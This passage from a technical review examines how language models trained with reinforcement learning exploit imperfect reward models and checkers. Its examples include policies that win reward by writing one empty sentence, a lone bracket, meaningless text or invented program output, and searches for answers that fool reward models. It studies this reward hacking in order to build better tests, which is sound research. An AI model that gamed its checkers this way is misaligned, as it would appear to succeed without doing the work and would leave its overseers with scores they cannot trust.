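But leaks can't explain every gain. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B's performance on KOR-Bench operations, for which *Model-Task Alignment* found no sign of a leak. Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best run overstates the typical effect, because picking it requires knowing which answers are correct.

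*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the cause as unresolved and notes that the gains on Qwen mostly disappear on AIME 2025. A large gain on MATH-500 after puzzle training therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the puzzles. Training a control model on the same puzzles with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on solving them correctly.

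### Learning the answer format

Some gains come from learning how to present an answer. In Kabra and colleagues' experiment, the control that rewarded only format raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's HotpotQA score from 2 to 43. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the standard chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

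*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a subtler sign of format learning. On LiveMathBench, a newer test with little evidence of leaked questions, accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, since this prompting requires no training and also shows the model the format.

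### Whether rewards for answers make the reasoning sound

If puzzle training teaches a way of reasoning, the written reasoning should affect the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of generated task. They cut the reasoning short after each token and recorded the probability of the model's final answer at that point. Their measure of causal importance is

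CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens of reasoning, p_T is the probability after all of it, and JS (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how much the two differ. CIR is close to zero if the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason. The researchers also removed the final answer from the reasoning, and counted the reasoning as sufficient if another language model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

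Training a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rewards for correct answers lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning also raised them.

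Kabra and colleagues' results are more encouraging. As the models trained on fictional worlds, their reasoning about real questions contained more of the correct intermediate answers. The two findings are compatible, because a question that requires several facts is hard to answer without finding them one at a time, while a model may learn to do a simple manipulation in a single pass.

More useful reasoning may also improve transfer. In *CRoS* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy from 2.0% to 34.5% on those two kinds, but only from 37.0% to 41.8% on five others. Accuracy on hard versions of those five stayed at 18.8%.

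The researchers then added a reward for reasoning in which the order of the steps matters. They measured this by shuffling the steps of each correct solution and checking how much less probable the answer became. With this reward, accuracy rose to 46.8% on the other puzzles and to 22.2% on the hard versions. When they instead rewarded CIR, which measures how important the reasoning is to the answer, accuracy on the other puzzles fell to 34.2%, below the untrained model.

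### Conditions for transfer

Puzzle training has transferred most clearly when the base model could already do part of the new task. But this isn't enough on its own. Sarangi and Salam's model could answer more than half of the OpenToM questions before training, and it hardly improved.

Transfer also seems to depend on whether the new task uses steps that the training rewards or demonstrates, such as looking up one fact after another or checking a calculation. A shortcut, like the one suspected in the theory-of-mind stories, lets a model skip those steps. Training models to imitate a reasoning model's solutions has worked better than training them to imitate text generated from templates, although no experiment has compared the two on the same puzzles.

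Qwen3-0.6B's gain from training on fictional worlds is among the best supported so far. Rewarding format alone barely helped, and the model also improved on a test with facts rewritten to prevent recall. Like the training questions, though, that test requires combining facts from several passages. Evidence for transfer from puzzles to mathematics is weaker, because much of it comes from Qwen models and tests that had leaked.

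## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect scorer

Unlike an exact checker, a learned scorer can overrate some answers, and both selection and training favour those answers. Held-out accuracy measures how well the scorer rates ordinary answers, but developers end up with the answers it rates highest.

### How selection multiplies a rare error

Suppose half of a policy's sampled answers to a puzzle are correct. Another 2% share one wrong form, such as a confident proof that every inhabitant is a knight, and the scorer rates answers of this form above all others. It ranks the remaining answers perfectly. If each test pair contains one correct and one wrong answer from the policy, the form appears in 4% of pairs, so the scorer's pairwise accuracy is 96%.

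Best-of-K returns an answer with the wrong form whenever at least one of the K answers has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^K. For 64 answers this is about 73%, although the form causes errors on only 2% of random samples. The chosen answer is correct only if none of the K answers has the wrong form and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.98^K − 0.48^K. The table gives both probabilities.

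| Answers sampled (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K returns the wrong form | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 73 | 99 |
| Best-of-K returns a correct answer | 50 | 73 | 87 | 85 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

Increasing the sample size helps at first because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer. Past some size, results get worse because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation.

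### Why pairwise accuracy doesn't predict the decline

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for problems with exact answers. Sampling two answers instead of one improves accuracy on a problem whenever pairwise accuracy on that problem is above 50%. With many samples, only the highest scores matter.

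Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

K* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 3, σ_c is 1 and σ_w is 2, pairwise accuracy is 91% and K* is about 90. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves pairwise accuracy at 91%, so a pairwise test can't distinguish the two scorers, but Best-of-K accuracy then approaches 100% as K grows.

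Real scores are only approximately normal, so Yano and colleagues also tested six reward models on 10,000 sampled answers to each problem in a collection covering mathematics, formal proof and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the sample grew, accuracy fell in some cases and rose slowly or levelled off in others. Where it fell, estimating K* from the scores and stopping sampling early gave better results than using the full sample.

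*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already reported that the gains from selecting answers with a reward model levelled off before 100 samples, although almost every problem had a correct answer somewhere in the full sample. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that a weaker policy kept gaining from larger samples, while a stronger one stopped early. A weak policy needs more attempts to produce any correct answer, so a small sample may contain none for the scorer to select.

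*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that overoptimisation was more apparent when the scorer had less training data, and stronger when some of its labels were wrong. A softened version of Best-of-K, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, limited the decline in the "true" score. That score came from another reward model, so the result is weaker evidence than a test with exact answers.

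Accepted answers are also more likely to be wrong on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are wrong if the policy is right half the time, but about half are wrong if it is right only 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same trend in practice. Human experts who rechecked accepted solutions found more false ones among problems that had needed more attempts.

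A scorer that chooses among partial solutions can do damage earlier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) examines a search in which a scorer repeatedly discarded the partial solutions it rated lowest. The table compares this search with independent sampling from the same policy, giving the difference, in percentage points, in the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Level 5 is the hardest.

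| Test problems | Did training include this level? | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | Yes | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 4 | No | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5 | Yes | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5 | No | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search improved results when it produced one solution but worsened them when it produced 32, especially at levels missing from training. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the scorer had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. But the comparison overstates how useful independent sampling is, because a developer would still have to find the correct solution among the 32.

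### Regret and safe training data

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy. If J(π) is the true reward that a policy π earns, its regret is

regret(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a policy that solves 80% of puzzles has a regret of 0.2.

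Let D be the distribution of puzzle-answer pairs in the scorer's training data. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri calls D safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if every policy that maximises the reward from a scorer within the error limit has a regret below L. A scorer's error is the difference between its reward and the true reward, averaged over D and divided by the range of the true reward.

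Theorem 3.1 is encouraging because it shows that if the distribution D gives every possible pair some chance of appearing, D is safe whenever the error ε is small enough. A generator that can produce every puzzle with every possible answer meets this condition, so a scorer with a small enough error must score the right answers highest.

Proposition 3.2 gives an error limit that is small enough:

ε < (L / √2) × min D × (1 − γ) × (range of J / range of R)

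Here min D is the probability of the rarest pair, R is the true reward for one step, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards in tasks with several steps. The last two factors together can't exceed 1, so ε must be smaller than min D. It must be this small because a large error on a rare pair barely changes the average. If a pair makes up one in 400 training examples, an error as large as the whole range of rewards adds only 0.0025 to the average.

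For 100 two-person puzzles with four possible answers each, and all 400 puzzle-answer pairs equally common, the formula requires an average error below about 0.00018 to keep regret below 0.1. This limit is stricter than necessary when the puzzles are separate, because a mistake on one puzzle affects the policy only on that puzzle. Regret reaches 0.1 only if the scorer ranks a wrong answer first on ten puzzles, which takes an average error of at least 10/400, or 0.025. For all valid eight-person puzzles with 256 answers each, the formula gives a limit of about 10⁻²⁷, while counting mistakes directly gives about 0.0004. Even the looser limit is hard to meet, and it assumes that every wrong answer is equally common in training.

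Proposition 3.3 covers training data, D, in which some wrong answers are rare. D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its answers have a total probability below ε in D. Suppose that ε is 1% and one form of wrong answer makes up 0.5% of the training pairs. A scorer could give that form 1.1 instead of 0 and every other answer its true reward. Its average error would be 0.0055, which is within the limit of ε, but the policy with the highest score would give that form of wrong answer on every puzzle.

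Adding examples of that form fixes only that form. Corollary 3.4 implies that no training distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose answers don't overlap, because those answers can't all be common in it. With ε at 1%, 100 bad forms are enough. Worked solutions can differ in language, layout and style, so they can take far more than 100 forms.

Fluri points out that this is a worst-case analysis. It covers every scorer within the error limit and ignores how likely training is to produce each one. Neural networks often do much better than the worst case, and a network trained on many wrong proofs will probably give low scores to similar new ones. The theorems show that a scorer with a low average error can still fail, but only experiments can show how often trained scorers do.

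### What a penalty for leaving the original model repairs

With the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score / β)

In the earlier example, suppose correct answers score 1, the overrated form scores 2 and all other answers score 0. The penalty weight β then determines what the policy writes.

| Penalty weight β | Correct answers | Overrated wrong form |
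|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 55% | 3% |
| 1 | 68% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 86% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage but also most of the improvement. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in training with rule-based rewards, where a stronger penalty limited the gains in reward. The best penalty weight depends on how badly the scorer errs, which developers usually don't know.

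Fluri and colleagues prove that training with a penalty and a sufficiently accurate scorer produces a policy with less regret than the original model, unless the original model is already optimal under the penalty. But they also prove that, even with the penalty, a scorer with low error can produce a policy with high regret if the original model is unlikely enough to give bad answers.

The penalty for always giving an answer that the original model gave with probability q is β × ln(1/q). For a one-in-a-million answer and β = 0.2, that is less than 3 points. If a scorer overrated that answer by 10 points, the policy would gain by switching to it, even though the mistake would add only 0.00001 to the scorer's average error on the original model's answers.

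### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

A scorer can also seem reliable because developers test it only with the policy that helped create its training data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together. The policy acted in a simulated world, a program compared pieces of its behaviour using the true reward, and the reward model learned from the comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

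One task was to make a simulated robot run. When the first policy trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, with the same number of comparisons, it earned more true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen reward model earned less. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first policy produced mostly good behaviour, so the reward model learned little about the bad behaviour that new policies start with. Similarly, a puzzle scorer trained on a strong solver's answers might work poorly for training a new solver.

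In a second task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Some reward models gave high scores to places in the other room, which the first policy had rarely visited, and some new policies then earned almost nothing. When five reward models were averaged, every new policy did at least as well as the first. Both tasks were simple, so averaging may not work as well for language models.

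In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model for a small grid world closely matched the true reward on its training data but had learned a different rule. In a new version of the world, that rule would have led an agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

### Reinforcement learning against learned checkers

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have failed badly as the only source of reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 problems, using scores from one of two process reward models. With Skywork's model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

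The policy trained on Qwen's checker learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's checker looks for wrong steps, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so this single sentence, which contains no mistake, scored very well. Kamoi and colleagues' FoVer also uses the lowest step score. This works when choosing among seven serious attempts, but a policy in training can learn to stop attempting the problem.

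When trained against Skywork's checker, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To measure how much style raised the score, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. Judging by accuracy on the training problems, the rest didn't come from better mathematics either. These problems were very hard for such a small model, so there were few correct answers for any scorer to reward, and the results might have been better on an easier task.

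The failure also occurs on easier problems. *Checking the Checkers* lists an experiment in which training on a process reward model's scores lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71.11% to 31.16%. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained only on a step checker's scores collapsed after about 30 iterations and began giving empty or very short answers. Training the checker on different labels stopped the empty answers, but the policy then put its whole solution into one long step, which still earned an undeserved reward.

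*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that better held-out accuracy can make a worse training signal. Its checkers compared each answer with a known correct one, which is easier than judging an answer alone, and judged only answers that a rule-based check had rejected. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter checker raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

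The policies trained with these checkers ranked in the opposite order. On six mathematics tests, the best average was 57.3% with the original checker, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one and 55.0% with the rule alone. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned checker's reward rose sharply, while the reward from GPT-4o, the researchers' reference, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single opening bracket or a long run of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned checker accepted.

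Not every learned checker failed. One three-billion-parameter checker gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, by contrast, writing out the checks let a checker handle longer lists. The two results are compatible because the checker in *Generative Verifiers* only chose among a fixed policy's answers, so no policy was learning to exploit it.

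### Errors that a policy can learn to repeat

Reinforcement learning doesn't exploit every error. If a checker rejects correct answers with probability r and accepts wrong ones with probability a, whatever they contain, a correct answer earns on average

J = (1 − r) − a

more than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this difference to model noisy rewards. With r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, J is 0.7, so correct answers still have a clear advantage and training is slower but moves in the right direction. Best-of-K has no such protection, because it can pick the one answer in 64 that a random error has lifted to the top.

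*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random reward errors with repeatable ones on generated arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers added these errors to the rewards from a program that had every correct answer. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

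In *Checking the Checkers*, accepting wrong answers did lasting harm to the policy's accuracy. With an exact checker, final accuracy was 85.6%. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word, then mostly stopped improving and finished at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write a short program and invent its output, and it finished at 0.6%.

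The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct number caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the second checker made more errors. The outcome depended more on how often the policy already produced the overrated kind of answer and how much extra reward that answer earned. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the policy to learn it.

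A checker's error rate can also change as policies improve. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker that, without access to reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Accuracy measured on one policy's mistakes may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on the next policy's.

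## Building tests that expose the gap

A model can pass one test by following a wrong rule that another test would expose, so developers need several kinds of tests. The table lists eight, roughly in order of how much their items differ from the training data.

| Test | Wrong rule it can detect | Wrong rule it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (new puzzles from the same generator) | Memorised answers to training puzzles | Any shortcut that works on that generator's puzzles |
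| Larger puzzles | A method that works only at the trained sizes | A shortcut that works at every size |
| A second generator | Reliance on the first generator's statistical features | Reliance on features that both generators share |
| Local perturbations | Memorised answers, or preferences that ignore the puzzle | A partial method that survives small changes |
| Reworded inputs | Reliance on names, phrases or layout | Faulty logic that is the same in any wording |
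| Unsolvable puzzles | The assumption that every puzzle has an answer | A habit of answering "unsolvable", unless solvable puzzles are mixed in |
| Another task | A rule that works only on puzzles | A shortcut that works on both tasks |
| Items searched for because the model fails them | Any wrong rule that the search comes across | Errors that the search can't reach |

In the SimpleLogic experiment, BERT passed the random split at every depth and failed only on the second generator's puzzles.

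Developers need to adapt local perturbations to test a scorer. One way is to offer it the same two answers before and after a change that reverses which one is right. In the earlier puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, for example, changing a leaf swapped their roles. A scorer that ignores the puzzle makes the same choice both times, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on single comparisons, but 0% if the developer counts only pairs in which both choices are right. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

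### Margins of error

If a model gets a share p of n test items right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 97% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points with 100 items and 1.1 with 1,000. The formula is inaccurate near 100%, and with 100 items it gives an impossible upper limit of 100.3%. The Wilson interval, which corrects for this, runs from 91.5% to 99.0% for 97 correct answers out of 100. Even a model that gets all 100 right could have a true error rate of about 3%.

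Both methods assume independent items. If a developer makes 1,000 test pairs from only 100 puzzles, a model that misreads one puzzle may get all ten of its pairs wrong. The pairs are then worth only as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of pairs per puzzle and ρ is the correlation between results on the same puzzle. With ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 270, and the margin at 97% accuracy rises to 2.0 points.

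All these margins account only for random variation in which items the generator produced. A million independent items would cut the margin to 0.03 points but give no information about accuracy on another distribution.

### Duplicates, repeated runs and baselines

Two puzzles that differ only in their characters' names are the same puzzle, but a text comparison can miss this. *Teaching by Failure* (Vejendla, 2025) filters new training examples by Jaccard similarity, the number of short runs of text that two examples share divided by the number that appear in either. The filter discards an example if the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.9. "Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight" and "Ondine says that Zephyr is not a knight" each contain six three-word runs and share two of them. Their similarity is 2/10, or 0.2, so the filter would keep both.

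A better check for puzzles replaces the names with numbers, puts the statements in a fixed order and compares the results. The program should try every way of numbering the inhabitants, because matching puzzles can look different when their inhabitants are numbered differently. This is feasible for small puzzles, since five inhabitants can be numbered in only 120 ways.

A margin of error also leaves out differences between training runs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same data in different orders. They then trained a policy that reliably found answers the first model scored high and the second scored low. On ordinary answers, the size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with quality, as judged by a larger reward model (−0.05). On the answers the policy found, the correlation was −0.70, so a large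 disagreement usually indicated a bad answer. Developers should therefore train a reward model several times and report the range of results on each test, especially the distant ones.

Two baselines help to interpret a score. One is the same language model before puzzle training, which shows how much the training added. The other is a classifier that uses only one surface feature, such as the length of the answer or the number of rules. For example, on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a rule that picks the answer in a typeset box would score 100%, but it would score 0% if the two answers swapped formats. A reward model that scores 95% on the original pairs has done worse than this rule, so its accuracy isn't evidence that it can judge mathematics.

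### Rewording and reWordBench

Swapping those formats is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, and it cut the accuracy of leading reward models from above 95% to as low as 73%. Wu and colleagues chose changes that should not affect which answer is better. Some put spaces around punctuation, introduce typos or paraphrase the text. Another adds the comment "bad" to every line of both programs in a pair.

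The changes also affected which model ranked first. Among seven standard scorers, the most accurate one on the original items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) found the same problem in tests of language models, where a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Automatic rewording can change the meaning, so it needs checking. Razin and colleagues read 40 answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased and found one invalid, because the question had only one correct answer and the paraphrase changed it. A second model flagged 9 of all 400 answers. If those nine were all in different pairs, 4.5% of the 200 pairs would be doubtful, enough to explain a small drop in accuracy. Puzzles are especially vulnerable, because changing "or" to "either ... or" can change the solution. A program that rewrites puzzles from templates and solves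 them again avoids this problem.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. The table shows the percentage accuracy of this model and of one trained in the standard way, on original and changed items.

| Items | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
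|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics and programming | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in every category, including for changes that were nothing like paraphrases. But the size of the drop is not enough to judge a model, since a scorer that guesses at random would show no drop. On safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop was not an improvement.

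Later reward models hold up somewhat better. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite training answers to make them better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy. They also paired answers with unrelated questions and trained the reward model to score these answers equally. On their reproduction of reWordBench, their model averaged 67.9%, against 60.0% for a standard one. But it scored 85.2% on the original RewardBench, so it still lost about a fifth of its accuracy on reWordBench.

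Newer step checkers can score reworded solutions consistently and still miss faulty logic. Tiwari and colleagues also tested the Skywork and Qwen checkers on altered mathematics solutions. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier usually changed the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a test that only reworded solutions would have made both checkers look robust. When the researchers attached a solution to an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's barely moved. When they inserted false assumptions, Qwen's checker scored some solutions near zero but barely changed its scores for many others.

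It is less clear whether language models in general become more robust as they improve. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that they do. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten recent models on tasks with one element changed at a time, and every model scored lower on both of its task collections. Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan-3-High both scored 64.0 on one collection before the changes, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because each collection has only 25 original tasks, but equal scores on unaltered tasks don't guarantee equal robustness.

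### Puzzles without a solution

Generators usually discard puzzles that have no solution, so a model may learn that an answer always exists. For example, a puzzle has no solution if Zoey says Oliver is a knight and Oliver says Zoey is a knave. If Zoey is a knight, Oliver is a knight too, but then his statement that Zoey is a knave must be true, which is a contradiction. If Zoey is a knave, Oliver is also a knave, but then his statement is true, which is impossible for a knave.

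In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test from solvable and unsolvable puzzles. To make a maze unsolvable, their program blocks a junction that every valid path uses, then searches the maze to confirm that no path remains. The test also includes arithmetic puzzles, Hamiltonian cycle problems and altered competition mathematics.

A developer has to measure accuracy separately on solvable and unsolvable puzzles. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the easy solvable mazes but correctly labelled 85.6% of the unsolvable ones. It may simply have been labelling most mazes unsolvable.

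Peng and colleagues trained models on 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems. A model earned 1 point for solving a problem or correctly identifying one as unsolvable, and lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 69.4% on solvable problems and from 38.8% to 87.5% on unsolvable ones.

Training on solvable problems alone had opposite effects on two models' ability to detect unsolvable ones. A Llama model with eight billion parameters solved more of the solvable problems (39.6%, up from 15.9%), but its detection of unsolvable ones fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. Qwen3-4B's detection improved to 62.6%. A developer therefore can't predict this side effect from the training data and has to test for it.

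The skill transferred unevenly to new kinds of puzzle. After the full training, Qwen3-4B detected 87.0% of unsolvable zebra puzzles, up from 69.0%, but only 15.8% of unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles, up from zero. It still solved only 8.8% of the solvable zebra puzzles, so some of its correct detections may again come from giving up.

If a reward model was trained only on pairs, its scores have no fixed meaning, so a low score for every assignment can't be read as "unsolvable". The developer can add "no solution" as a candidate answer to this test and check that it scores highest on unsolvable puzzles and below the correct answer on solvable ones.

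### Searching for failures and training on them

Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to find answers that a reward model overrates. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from a second one, the policy earns

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold is the average score of ordinary answers to the same question. The weight λ is usually above 1, which gives extra weight to a low second score, and the constant C is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it. The search finds only answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses mistakes that they share.

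When the search was run against a leading reward model from Skywork, people judged the answer the search found to be worse than an ordinary one in all 50 cases. Some of these answers just repeated the question. For two Nvidia models, people judged the search's answer to be worse in 83% and 79% of cases. One of these models rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the other rewarded text without punctuation.

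The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an answer from the search. They retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a standard one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost none of the benefit. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The whole process took three times as much computation as standard training.

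*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025; published at ICML 2026) trains a generator and a step checker against each other. The generator, a language model, rewrites a correct step. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the checker accepts it, earns nothing if the checker catches it, and loses 1 if the step is still correct. The checker earns 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 1 for each mistake. Half of the checker's training steps are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the checker doesn't forget old errors. An automatic comparison with the numbers, names and order of operations in a reference solution decides whether a step is wrong, so the labels are less certain than those of a proof checker.

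Juneja and colleagues used the checker to guide four language models and report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival checker, but their scores for individual tests give an average of about 2.3 points. On MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the training data, the new checker did 0.9 points worse on average, so all of the gain came from the other four tests. The largest reported gain was 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance examination.

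The checker also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with it reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer. But the checker still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind.

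Vejendla's method, counter-example-driven curricula, applies the same idea to solvers. In each of five rounds, a program generates 50,000 problems, the model answers them, and an exact checker finds the mistakes. The model then trains on its earlier data plus the failed problems with their correct answers. The table shows the results for small models that began with 10,000 short problems. The extrapolation score is the area under the accuracy-versus-length curve for problems longer than those in the initial data.

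| Task | Accuracy on familiar lengths, initial data only | With failed problems | Extrapolation score, initial data only | With failed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.2% | 99.4% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Sorting | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Matching brackets | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.11 | 0.82 |

The random split would have shown almost no difference between the two methods. However, the program generated longer additions in later rounds, so the model had already seen some of the "longer" test lengths. A curriculum that also moved to longer additions but didn't select failures is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.15, so selecting failures still seems to help a lot. The benefit hardly extended to subtraction. After training on addition, the model solved 5.2% of subtraction problems, compared with 0.1% for the model that had only the initial data.

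### Are adversarially chosen items fair?

Critics object that adversarially chosen items make a reward model look worse than it is. Suppose a reward model judges 10,000 ordinary pairs with 97% accuracy, and a developer collects its 300 mistakes into a new test. The model will get 0% on this test, but that score doesn't measure how often it will fail in use.

The test also makes other scorers look better by comparison. A second scorer with the same overall accuracy would get 97% of those 300 pairs right if its mistakes were independent of the first scorer's, but 50% if it shared half of them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that choosing items this way can especially lower the scores of models built from the same pretrained model as the one used to choose them. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the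 strongest filtering left all the models between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few items could change their ranking. Failures can also be specific to one scorer. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment, answers that fooled the Skywork model transferred only weakly to other models, and attacks on the two Nvidia models did not transfer between them.

The objection is right about error rates and rankings, but adversarial items have other uses. A scorer that had learned the rules of Knights and Knaves would never give a wrong assignment the highest score, however that assignment was chosen, so a single clear counterexample shows that the scorer follows some other rule. GENIES's probing shifts use the same logic, with items on which the intended rule and a likely wrong rule give different answers.

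Adversarial items also reveal rare failures that selection or training could make common. Developers should therefore report both how often each failure occurs in ordinary samples and how much searching it took to find.

Failing to find a flaw in a checker is weaker evidence than finding one. Tiwari and colleagues searched for meaningless strings of text that raise the scores of faulty solutions. With 100 tokens, they raised a small Skywork checker's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same kind of search lowered the Qwen checker's score from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen checker still failed completely when a policy trained against it, because the policy found a different flaw. To compare checkers fairly, a developer should run a new search against each one, with several methods and the same amount of computation.

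### Testing a scorer trained on 1,000 puzzles

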